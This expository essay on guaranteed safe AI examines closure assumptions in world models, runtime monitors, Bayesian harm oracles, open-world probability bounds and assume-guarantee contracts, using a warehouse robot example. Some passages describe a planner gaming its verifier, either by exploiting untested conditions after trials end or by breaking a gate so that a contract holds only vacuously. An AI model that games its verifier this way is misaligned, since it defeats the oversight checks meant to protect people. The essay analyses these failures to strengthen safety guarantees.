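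The argument is weaker against monitors that don't need to recognise novelty. A laser scanner can stop the robot for any solid object in its path, whether it's a worker, a dog or something nobody has seen before. This still depends on where engineers mount the scanner, since one near the floor may miss a forklift's raised forks.

Monitors can also misclassify events they observe. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem. To detect this near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich wants organisations to treat near misses as symptoms of a fault in the system, but they can do so only for near misses that somebody notices.

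### Why monitor a guarantee?

If *R* ⊆ *M* were certain, the guarantee would be unconditional, and Hatfield-Dodds would be right that monitoring is pointless for anyone who has one. No accurate observation could contradict the model, so every alarm would be false. Developers who install a monitor are admitting that their model may be wrong.

But ModelPlex shows how a monitor can be part of a guarantee. On its own, the water tank's proof applies only if the real tank always behaves like the model. A monitor lets engineers confirm at each reading that the proof has applied so far, so they only have to assume that the tank won't depart too far from the model before the fallback takes over. Because this assumption is weaker, the monitor strengthens the guarantee.

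Dalrymple and colleagues also defend monitoring as "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection in case one fails. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the first. Suppose the robot's model omits something dangerous on one trip in 100, and the monitor misses one danger in ten. If the two failures are independent, a danger gets past both on one trip in 1,000. If the monitor misses exactly the dangers that the model omits, a danger still gets past both on one trip in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much the diversity helps in a particular case.

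A monitor derived from the same model as the proof is a poor independent check, because it describes the world in the same terms. It can catch a false rule about a quantity it measures, such as when a crate moves although the model says crates never do. It can't catch a danger that doesn't show up in its readings, and the proof doesn't cover that danger either. A separate team that hadn't seen the robot's model of cells and crates might start by asking how much weight the floor can bear, and fit a load sensor under the platform.

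## Can a probability bound cover events that nobody modeled?

Engineers will fit a load sensor under the platform only if one of them considers the floor. Probability seems to offer a way around this problem. They could assign a small probability to whatever they have probably missed and have the verifier bound the total risk instead of proving that nothing can go wrong.

An ordinary probability model assigns no probability to an event it leaves out. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a research proposal, distinguishes the "known unknowns" that such models handle from the "unknown unknowns" that an AI system doesn't model. Whether a crate is in cell B can be a known unknown for the warehouse robot. If its model doesn't include floors, a floor collapse is an unknown unknown and has no probability in the model.

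### A prior of zero

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. When data *D* arrive, it updates the probability of each hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*h*) · P(*D* | *h*) / Σ P(*h*′) · P(*D* | *h*′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis in the set. A hypothesis outside the set has P(*h*) = 0, which is a closure assumption about hypotheses. The right-hand side is then zero whatever the data are.

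Suppose the robot's bumper reports an obstruction on three trips in a row. The learner has two hypotheses, each with a prior of one half. Either the bumper is faulty and gives a false report on one trip in 1,000, or crates slide into the aisle on one trip in 100. Three reports in a row are 1,000 times as likely under the crate hypothesis, so the learner now assigns it a probability of 99.9%. But the obstructions are actually workers crossing the aisle, which neither hypothesis includes, and each further report raises the probability the learner assigns to the wrong explanation.

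A person might notice that three reports in a row are a one-in-a-million event even if crates do slide, and start looking for another explanation. Bayes' rule doesn't prompt that search, because it only compares the hypotheses in the set with each other. If the data are impossible under all of them, the denominator is zero and the posterior probabilities are undefined.

### A grain of truth

The standard way to rule out such cases is to assume that the truth is in the set. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993, for players in a repeated game who try to predict each other's moves, and called it a "grain of truth". Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, distinguish two versions. In the strong version, the true environment μ has a positive prior weight *w*(μ). The learner's overall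 forecast ξ is the weighted average of all its hypotheses, so for every event *E*

ξ(*E*) ≥ *w*(μ) · μ(*E*)

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 1% and gives an event a 20% chance, the learner initially gives that event a probability of at least 0.2%. The weaker version requires only that the learner never assign zero probability to an event that has a positive chance of happening. The robot's learner fails even this requirement, because a collision with a worker can happen but no hypothesis in its set allows one.

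The condition is especially hard to meet when the environment contains other reasoners, because each player needs hypotheses about the others, whose strategies depend on their own hypotheses about that player. After a series of impossibility results, Wyeth and colleagues constructed a set of strategies that contains every computable one, along with the best strategies for players who hold beliefs over that same set. This solves the mathematical problem, but the strategies are only limit-computable. A program can get arbitrarily close to the right answer, but it can't compute how close it is at any given moment, and a gatekeeper that has to decide on a move within a second needs that information.

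In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that the condition that one of the hypotheses fully describes the world is implausible for any AI system operating in it. The world contains the system itself and others at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses small enough to compute with can include a complete description of the world.

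### The cautious oracle

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has also worked on a verifier that doesn't require knowing which theory of the world is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a committee in which one member has the correct theory. That member could be outvoted on whether an action is dangerous, but if the committee adopts the most alarming forecast of any member, it can't underestimate the danger. Because some alarming theories are absurd, the oracle uses only those that the data leave reasonably plausible.

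To decide which theories those are, it ranks them by their posterior probability, which is their probability after updating on the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the robot has three theories about an aisle at night:

- The aisle is empty (posterior 90%, chance of harm on the next move 0.1%).
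- A cleaner sometimes works there (8%, chance of harm 3%).
- People cross it all night (2%, chance of harm 50%).

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 1.3%. With α = 0.05, the oracle keeps the theory about the cleaner, whose share is 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, and drops the theory that people cross all night, whose share is 2%. The risk estimate is then 3%, the highest forecast among the remaining theories. With α = 0.01, the oracle keeps all three theories, and the estimate is 50%.

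Bengio and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory τ* stays among the retained theories forever, so that the highest forecast never falls below the true risk. The condition is

α < δ · P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior probability of the true theory. For 95% assurance and a true theory that started at 10%, α must be below 0.005, so in the example the oracle has to report 50%. If the true theory started at zero, no positive α is small enough, and the guarantee disappears. Even when the prior isn't zero, nobody knows its value, because nobody knows which theory is true.

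A simpler result applies to data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The oracle picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, and once there are enough data, that theory's forecast is at least as high as the true risk. This also requires the true theory to have a positive prior probability, P(τ*) > 0. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the available theories that best predict the observations. A theory that leaves out workers might predict the movements of crates almost perfectly and still underestimate the risk of hitting someone.

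The experiment by Bengio and colleagues meets this condition by design, because the true theory is always among those the agent considers. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent begins by giving each of the 1,024 possible strings the same probability. A 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games for each setting, an α near zero made the oracle reject almost every action, while an α near one led to frequent explosions. Values in between performed roughly like simple averaging. The experiment is a fair test of how much caution reduces performance, but it can't show what happens when the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues list the need to include the true theory as an open problem, and suggest working with partial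 theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong.

### Objects without names

One way to open the set is to let a model contain things nobody has listed. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for probability models in which the number of objects is uncertain and two names may refer to the same thing. These models, called open-universe models, drop the assumptions of domain closure and unique names, which a database uses to exclude unlisted workers and duplicate labels.

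Stuart Russell, another of BLOG's designers, explains in the review article *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) that such a model generates a possible world step by step, and that some steps add objects instead of describing existing ones. A "number statement" gives the probabilities for how many. In Russell's example, an area has up to three geological fault regions with up to four houses each, and there are exactly 317,680,374 possible worlds with a positive probability. A world with a fifth house in one region has a probability of zero, so the upper limit is a closure assumption too. The modeller can avoid it with a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number a positive probability. If the number of people in cell B has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.01, the chance that B contains anyone is

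1 − *e*^(−0.01) ≈ 1.0%

This calculation doesn't use a list of workers, so a visitor counts as much as an employee. The approach suits tasks where objects must be inferred from indirect evidence. For example, Russell describes a system that monitors compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty by inferring seismic events from recorded vibrations.

But a number statement always applies to a type of object that somebody has named, such as people or houses. The model's vocabulary determines which worlds are possible, so a model with only workers and crates can include a million unexpected workers but cannot represent a floor. The designers also have to justify the mean of 0.01.

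### Facts with a small chance

Probabilistic databases attach a probability to each fact they list instead of treating it as certain, but they normally give every unlisted fact a probability of zero. Grohe and Lindner (2018), in *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption*, give the example of a database of office temperatures from unreliable sensors. If the database contained no reading between 20.2 and 20.5 degrees, a temperature of 20.3 degrees would have a probability of zero.

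This is a particular problem for systems that collect facts from the web. Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck point out in *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2016) that these systems keep only the most likely facts because they can't store the rest. Storing a probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would take 196 exabytes. The systems also keep adding facts that previously had a probability of zero, and a Bayesian update can't raise a probability from zero.

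Ceylan and colleagues propose that an unlisted fact may have any probability from 0 to a chosen limit λ. A query then returns a range of probabilities. If the query contains no "not", the lower end comes from setting every unlisted fact's probability to 0, and the upper end from setting them all to λ.

Suppose the warehouse keeps a register of 20 workers and a table of where each of them probably is. The table has no entry that puts anyone in cell B. With λ = 0.001, and treating the workers as independent, which is the standard assumption in these databases,

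P(some worker is in B) ∈ [0, 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰] = [0, 0.0198]

Under the closed-world assumption, the probability would be 0. Now it is at most 1.98%, so a gatekeeper with a 2% risk limit would allow a single move into B. If the workers' movements weren't independent, the bound would rise only to 2%, the sum of 20 chances of 0.1%.

The interval still depends on the register being complete. If an unlisted visitor is also in the building, the upper end should be 1 − 0.999²¹, or 2.08%, and the gatekeeper should stop the move. The database allows for missing facts about the people on the register but not for missing people, because Ceylan and colleagues assume a fixed, finite list of individuals.

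Grohe and Lindner remove that restriction by allowing infinitely many possible individuals. They can't give each the same small chance of being in B, because then B would contain infinitely many of them with probability 1. The chances must have a finite sum, so the modeller has to choose how fast they shrink from one individual to the next. Few people could defend a particular rate for visitors, let alone for kinds of object they have never considered.

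A long register also weakens the bound. With 5,000 people and the same λ, the upper end is 99.3%, which is useless to the gatekeeper. Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019) find the same effect in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, where the upper bound on the probability that any scientist lives in Springfield, with 500 people, is 1 − 10⁻¹⁹¹. They tighten it by limiting the average probability of a fact. For example, requiring that at most 5% of people are scientists and at most 0.5% live in Springfield lowers the bound to 0.96. If a head count in the warehouse showed that B contains at most 0.01 people on average, the upper end for 5,000 people would drop from 99.3% to about 1%. The added assumption is worthwhile because anyone with a camera can check it, but it has to remain true after the shifts change.

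In a system that collects facts from the web, λ is the threshold below which the system discards a fact, so it limits the probability of anything the system has examined and rejected. The system can't have examined an event that nobody has thought of, so for such an event λ is just a number that the designers picked.

### The worst case over a set

The interval for cell B comes from a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in the unlisted facts. Imprecise probability is the general theory of reasoning with such sets. If *C* is the set and *f* is the value of an outcome, a cautious agent judges an action by its lower expectation:

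E̲[*f*] = min over *P* in *C* of E_*P*[*f*]

Suppose a completed delivery is worth 1, a collision is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0. An agent with a single estimate of 0.5% for the chance of a worker in B expects 0.995 − 0.5, or about +0.5, from driving, so it drives. An agent that considers the whole interval uses the upper end, about 1.98%, and expects about 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so it waits.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends this to agents that learn. Aryal and colleagues explain that it separates uncertainty to which one can reasonably assign probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, where there are no grounds for assigning any. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second. A hypothesis can therefore be deliberately vague. For example, "People enter B on at most 2% of moves, in whatever pattern"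 is true in many different worlds and doesn't require anyone to predict who walks where.

Taking the worst case again after every observation can make an agent abandon its own plan, because the worst hypothesis for the whole day need not be the worst for the afternoon. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this with some extra bookkeeping. Each element of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor *c* and an offset *b*, and it values a plan with return *f* at

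*c* · E_μ[*f*] + *b*

When an observation rules out some courses of events, the agent moves the value they would have had into *b* instead of deleting it. Its later choices then stay consistent with the plan that had the best worst case at the start. If the set has one element and there is no Knightian uncertainty, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case losses were lower than those of ordinary learning agents. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's decision. But the agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it can't steer a robot whose position depends on its last move.

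Vague hypotheses make it much easier to include a true one (a "grain of truth"), because each only has to describe part of the world correctly. The guarantee still covers only the worlds that the set of hypotheses allows. If people enter B on 5% of moves but every hypothesis limits the rate to 2%, the calculated worst case understates the risk. Widening the set until it allows every world makes every action look disastrous, as with plain nondeterminism.

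### A budget for being wrong

Instead of describing the missing events, one can try to bound how often the model is wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan of *n* steps is safe relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

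(1 − ε)ⁿ

To derive this, let *G*ₖ be the event that the model is right at step *k*. By the chain rule of probability,

P(*G*₁ and … and *G*ₙ) = P(*G*₁) · P(*G*₂ | *G*₁) · … · P(*G*ₙ | *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ₋₁)

If each factor is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies and nothing goes wrong.

The factors are conditional, so ε must bound the chance of an error at each step given that there have been none before it. A bound on each step taken separately supports only the weaker guarantee 1 − *n*ε. For example, suppose the model is certain to make exactly one error in 10,000 steps, at a step chosen uniformly at random. Its chance of an error at any particular step is 0.0001, but its chance of completing all 10,000 steps without one is zero.

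Even with the right kind of ε, long plans use up the assurance quickly. For ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps,

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At one step per second, the robot takes less than three hours to reach that point. The real chance of a safe run may be much higher than 37%, because many errors in a model are harmless. The designers need an ε of about 0.0000001, a thousand times smaller, for 99.9% assurance over the same 10,000 steps.

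### Where could ε come from?

Testing is the obvious source. If an error has probability *p* per step, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statisticians' rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting an ε of 0.0001 takes 30,000 steps without an error, which the robot could complete in a working day. Supporting an ε of 0.0000001 takes 30 million, or almost a year of driving day and night, and the count must start again if the model changes. Even then, the designers have only 95% confidence in the figure, so they can't honestly report 99.9% assurance overall.

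Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar example when they discuss testing. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But by the rule of three, the test only shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing.

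Testing is attractive here because it doesn't require anyone to name the causes of failure. A bound based on a measured failure rate can cover workers, dogs and oil on the floor even if nobody modelled them, as long as they all turn up during the trials about as often as they will later.

A probability bound estimated from trials can cover events that nobody modeled, but it still assumes a closed range of conditions, because later operation has to resemble the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The system's own behaviour would then have changed the conditions under which engineers tested it. A weak platform can also hold for 30,000 test crossings and fail later, because each crossing damages it slightly. And a planner that searches for routes the verifier will accept may start using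 the platform only after the tests are over.

The testers must also be able to recognise an error. If they compare the model with the robot's readings of which cells are occupied, they will record a success every time the floor sags. Counting injuries instead would catch whatever the model leaves out, but estimating the rate of fatal accidents this way would mean waiting for them to happen, and there are no trials to count for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

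### When the argument itself is flawed

For rare disasters, then, people have to rely on arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what to make of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) · P(¬*A*)

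The report gives only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, and a more precise calculation within the same argument wouldn't reduce that risk.

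A safety proof is the extreme case. If the verifier has proved that the robot can't hit anyone in the model, P(*X* | *A*) is zero, and the first term vanishes. What remains is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | ¬*A*) · P(¬*A*)

A proof leaves risk only in the cases where its argument fails. The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula bounds one part of that risk, since the chance that the model goes wrong somewhere in *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

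Ord and colleagues divide a sound argument into an adequate theory (*T*), an adequate model (*M*) and a correct calculation (*C*). Treating the calculation as independent of the other two,

P(*A*) = P(*T*) · P(*M* | *T*) · P(*C*)

Machine-checked proofs can greatly raise P(*C*), and well-tested physics can bring P(*T*) close to 1 for a warehouse, but neither raises P(*M* | *T*). If there is a 1% chance that the designers left out something that matters, P(*A*) can't exceed 99%, however small and trustworthy the checker is.

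The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is a historical example of this kind of failure. Its designers understood the physics and predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

Aviation shows a similar pattern over a much longer record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, often because engineers had misjudged the system's surroundings or missed a hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby count eight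 steps in the engineering of critical systems and find only three of them in guaranteed safe AI. One missing step is hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm in its environment, although they allow that it may be implicit. The criticism seems fair, because that search is the main way to raise P(*M* | *T*) before anyone gets hurt.

The decomposition has no closure assumption of its own, because an argument is either sound or it isn't. But ¬*A* doesn't describe what might go wrong, so P(*X* | ¬*A*) is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede this. They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the risk, replying that when the estimated risk is one in a billion, almost any value of P(*X* | ¬*A*) is higher.

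One analysis put the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would produce planet-destroying "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a large danger.

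Independent arguments can reduce P(¬*A*). A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments, each of which still works if the one before it fails: any tiny black holes would evaporate; stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge; and if they could, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars.

Engineers can also reduce P(*X* | ¬*A*) without knowing what the flaw is. A robot that weighs 20 kilograms and moves at walking pace is less likely to kill someone than one that weighs a tonne, whether the model left out a worker or a patch of oil.

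## Which guarantees survive when the model may be incomplete?

If the warehouse robot's records correctly place crate 1 in cell C, that fact holds no matter what else the records leave out. The claim that nothing harmful will happen is less secure, because a single event missing from the records can make it false. A short proof about database queries makes this difference precise.

### Why "no harm" is never certain by itself

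Let *D* be a set of recorded facts, all of them positive and true, and let *Q* be a query that uses "and", "or" and "some" but never "not" or "all". Such a query is monotone. As *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) defines the term, its output never shrinks when someone adds a fact *f*:

*Q*(*D*) ⊆ *Q*(*D* ∪ {*f*})

Under the open-world assumption, every complete world consistent with *D* contains the facts in *D* and perhaps others. Adding facts can't remove an answer to *Q*, so any answer *Q* returns on *D* is true in all these worlds, which makes it a certain answer.

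Now let *H*(*e*) mean that *e* is a harmful event, and suppose *D* lists none. Invent a name *n* that doesn't occur in *D*, and let

*D*′ = *D* ∪ {*H*(*n*)}

*D*′ contains everything in *D*, so it is one of the complete worlds. It also includes a harmful event, so "There is no harmful event" is false in *D*′ and therefore isn't certain. The same argument works for any set of positive facts, so collecting more of them, even records of a million safe deliveries, can't make the claim certain.

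Only a constraint can exclude *D*′. If Σ is a set of general rules that every world must obey, "there is no harmful event" is certain exactly when

*D* ∪ Σ ∪ {∃*e* *H*(*e*)} is contradictory

*Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012) uses the same test for open-world queries in general. No program can perform this test for every first-order query, but the paper shows that a program can do so when every "not" in the query is guarded, meaning roughly that it applies only to things a positive statement has already mentioned.

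If the test succeeds, the facts and rules entail that the list of harmful events is complete and empty. That is a closure assumption, so every safety proof under open-world semantics needs one. Engineers can still choose which closure assumption to rely on, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Some negative claims require only that the records be complete about the things they name. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* also covers queries whose output never shrinks as long as each added fact mentions at least one new individual. "Crate 1 is not in A" is an answer of this type, since the only fact that could overturn it mentions crate 1 and A, which are both already in the records. Discovering a new object can't make that claim false, but it could falsify "Nothing but the robot is in A", because the new object might be in A. A guarantee that the robot won't hit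 any crate in the records therefore assumes less than a guarantee that it won't hit anything.

### Putting the conditions in the theorem

Engineers can state the closure openly as a premise. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, give a scheme for this:

environment properties, specification ⊢ requirement

The requirement describes what people want to be true in the world, so it corresponds to the safety specification in guaranteed safe AI. The "specification" here covers only what the machine does at its interface with the world. The environment properties connect this specification to the requirement, and they must hold however the machine behaves.

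Their example is a turnstile at a zoo, where nobody should enter without paying. The software receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. But it can't detect whether anyone has gone in. Jackson and Zave therefore derive the requirement in two steps:

number of entries ≤ number of pushes ≤ number of coins

The mechanism guarantees the first inequality, because a visitor has to push the barrier before it lets them in, and the next visitor can't push until the previous one has entered. The software guarantees the second by locking the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. A hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the software has that long to lock the barrier.

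Jackson and Zave also show how to handle a gap in their knowledge. They knew how the barrier behaves if lock and unlock signals alternate, but not what two lock signals in a row would do. The barrier might break or stay locked for good. They write that they "do not know, and therefore must not describe" what would happen, and they require the software never to send such a sequence. The robot's designers could likewise leave the strength of the platform under cell B unknown and forbid routes across it, though this method works only for gaps that somebody has noticed.

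The proof about the turnstile doesn't cover every way into the zoo. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home. Climbing over the barrier doesn't count as an entry, so the inequalities still hold when visitors get in that way, even though the zoo loses money.

By ordinary logic, one can move the environment properties into the conclusion:

specification ⊢ (environment properties → requirement)

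This theorem assumes nothing about the world outside the machine, so no event there can refute it. When its "if" part is false, the theorem is still true but protects nobody. For the robot, the theorem might be "if nobody enters B during the move, the robot does not enter an occupied cell", which is still true when the worker steps into B. The "if" part identifies what people have to prevent, like the weight limit on a bridge.

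*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine-learning systems, warns that failures often arise because assumptions about the environment are underspecified, get violated or change over time. Stating a condition makes these problems easier to look for but doesn't prevent them.

### Conditions that the machine can break

An assume-guarantee contract is a conditional guarantee that pairs what a system assumes about its environment with what it guarantees in return. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi describe a version in which a system fulfils the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the system and its environment together satisfy the assumption.

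Contracts let different teams verify different components, using one component's guarantee as another's assumption. But this reasoning can fail when two guarantees depend on each other. Suppose the robot stays away from the gate as long as the gate is shut, and the gate stays shut as long as the robot doesn't hit it. Both statements are true even while the robot is ramming an open gate, so they don't prove that the gate stays shut or that the robot stays away. The usual fix is to start with the gate shut and the robot away from it, and to have each component guarantee its next step as long as the other has met its guarantee so far. It then follows by induction that both guarantees hold at every step.

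The words "the system and its environment together" also create a loophole. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) considers a system that must keep an output signal on until an input arrives. The system can't force the input to arrive, so it needs an assumption. Assuming "the input arrives eventually" is enough. But assuming "the output is off at some point" would also work formally, because the system could keep the output on forever, which would make the assumption false and fulfill the contract vacuously.

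The robot's contract might be "if the gate stays locked, the robot hits nobody". A plan that starts by breaking the gate satisfies this contract even if the robot then hits someone, because the gate did not stay locked. A planner that searches for anything the verifier will accept might find such a plan. Jackson and Zave's scheme excludes it by allowing only environment properties that hold regardless of the machine's behaviour. A gatekeeper that accepts contracts would need the same rule, so someone would have to show that no permitted plan can break the gate.

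*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* also aims to restrict the environment "as little as possible". Assuming that the input arrives at the second step would also make the system's task possible, but it excludes many environments in which the system would have worked.

### Safe in every environment

Module checking, which Kupferman and Vardi introduced in 1996, tests whether a system has a property in every possible environment, so it assumes nothing about which one the system will face. Their example is a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches to an endless line of people. The environment depends on whether each person likes ham, cheese or both.

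For some properties, a single check covers every environment. The check uses the maximal environment, which leaves every choice open, as if everyone in the line liked both fillings. Any other environment only removes behaviours, so if a property that must be true of every behaviour, such as "the machine never serves two sandwiches at once", holds in the maximal environment, it holds in all the others. For important classes of such properties, the check takes time proportional to the size of the system.

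This shortcut fails for properties about what remains possible. "The machine can always eventually serve ham" is true in the maximal environment but false if none of the customers like ham. Checking such properties against every environment is much harder, and in the worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the property.

Most safety rules constrain every behaviour, so the shortcut applies. The earlier model, in which any cell may become occupied at any time, is a maximal environment for the warehouse. The robot can't satisfy "never enter an occupied cell" there, but it can satisfy "never set off while the scanner reports something in the next cell". Fallbacks, however, often depend on some behaviour being possible. For example, "the robot can always get back to its charger" holds in the maximal environment because the route might be clear, but it fails in a warehouse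 where a pallet permanently blocks the route.

Godefroid's *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* describes module checking as testing whether a system satisfies a property "no matter what its environment does". In these models the environment acts only through a designated set of inputs, so "every environment" means every sequence of those inputs. The workers may do anything the robot's scanner can report, in any order, but the model includes a floor collapse only if the designers have declared an input for it.

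Kupferman and Vardi note that module checking is the special case of an assume-guarantee contract in which the assumption is always true. Anyone who knows more about the environment can add an assumption. In their example, it may help to know that a sandwich machine is in a vegetarian village.

### Declaring one list complete

Engineers can apply the closed-world assumption only to the lists they have checked, rather than to the whole database or none of it. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* cites several researchers who have formalised such "local" closed-world assumptions, including Amihai Motro in 1989, Alon Levy in 1996, and Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld in 1997.

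*System and method for obtaining complete and correct answers* (Levy, 1999) gives a test that fits the proof above. An answer is complete if inserting missing facts could not change it. Suppose the warehouse has declared the list of things in B complete, but not the list for C. A missing row could then put a worker in C but not in B, so "B is clear" is certain and "C contains only crate 1" is not.

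A planner needs some way to acquire these declarations. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built such a planner for a software agent that works through UNIX commands. The agent keeps one database of facts it knows and another of statements of the form LCW(φ), short for "local closed world", each meaning that the first database lists every true instance of φ. To look up a claim, the agent first checks the database of facts. If the claim isn't there, it is false if an LCW statement covers it and unknown otherwise.

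The agent gets these closures through observation. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, so after running it the agent may conclude that any other file is absent. The "-a" is necessary because plain "ls" omits files whose names begin with a dot. Golden and colleagues stress that this conclusion isn't a closed-world assumption, because the agent has carried out an action that provides the information.

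For the robot, a full scan of cell B would justify

LCW(*x* is in B)

and the planner could then derive that no worker is in B, even if nobody had ever listed the workers. As with "ls", this requires a scan that really is exhaustive.

An agent can also lose a closure. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and then moves in a file of unknown length, its list of lengths is no longer complete. Golden and colleagues call this domain growth. Moving a file out leaves the list complete. Their planner detects when its own plans would cause domain growth and can respond by checking the new file's length. But it can't detect a change that someone else makes without telling it, and they assume that no such change invalidates its information.

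They mention that this assumption can be relaxed by giving each belief an expiry time. In the warehouse, if the nearest door is 6 metres from B and people walk at 1.5 metres per second, a scan that finds B clear remains valid for 4 seconds. A forklift travelling at 4 metres per second would cut that to 1.5 seconds. The closure is then a claim about how fast things in the building can move, which seems easier to defend than a claim that nobody will come.

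Some actions don't require a list of the things they affect. One UNIX command makes every file in a directory readable by a group of users, and the agent can run it without knowing which files are there. Cutting the power to a rail stops every machine that draws its power from that rail, listed or not.

### Making the assumption true

Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. In Jackson and Zave's zoo example, visitors decide when to push the barrier, but the software can prevent a push by locking it. The software can neither cause nor prevent the insertion of coins. Their derivation still works because pushes are the only event the software needs to control.

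A fence around the robot's aisle, with a gate that locks, would do the same for the warehouse. The robot would follow a fixed sequence:

1. Lock the gate.
2. Scan the whole aisle.
3. Move only if the scan finds nothing but the robot and the recorded crates.
4. Unlock the gate after the robot has stopped.

The order matters. If the scan came first, a worker could walk in before the gate locked.

The proof now works by induction. The scan shows that B is clear at the start and that nothing in the aisle except the robot can move. Nothing can enter while the gate is locked. So until the robot arrives, if B is clear at one moment, it is still clear at the next. This is Reiter's successor-state axiom for "B is clear". The axiom was false in an open building, but the fence makes it true while the gate is locked.

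Enforced closure has an advantage over a list of causes, because a fence also keeps out things nobody has thought of. It stops a dog or a runaway trolley as well as a worker, provided they can't climb or break it. The designers need to know how high and strong the fence is, but they don't need to predict everything that might approach it.

It does nothing about hazards already inside, so the weak platform is as dangerous as before. It also prevents people from using the aisle while the robot is moving. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers have built adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is "known or controllable", citing aircraft controllers as an example. Much of the world, including public streets and conversations, isn't controllable in this way.

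### Promising only outputs

Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can check only specifications that relate inputs to outputs. An allowlist is the simplest of these. It is a list *L* of permitted outputs, and a gate blocks everything else, so that

for every input *x*, output(*x*) ∈ *L*

This guarantee holds whatever happens outside the machine, as long as the gate works and nothing bypasses it. As with Omohundro's list of approved DNA sequences, a missing entry blocks legitimate work but does not reduce safety.

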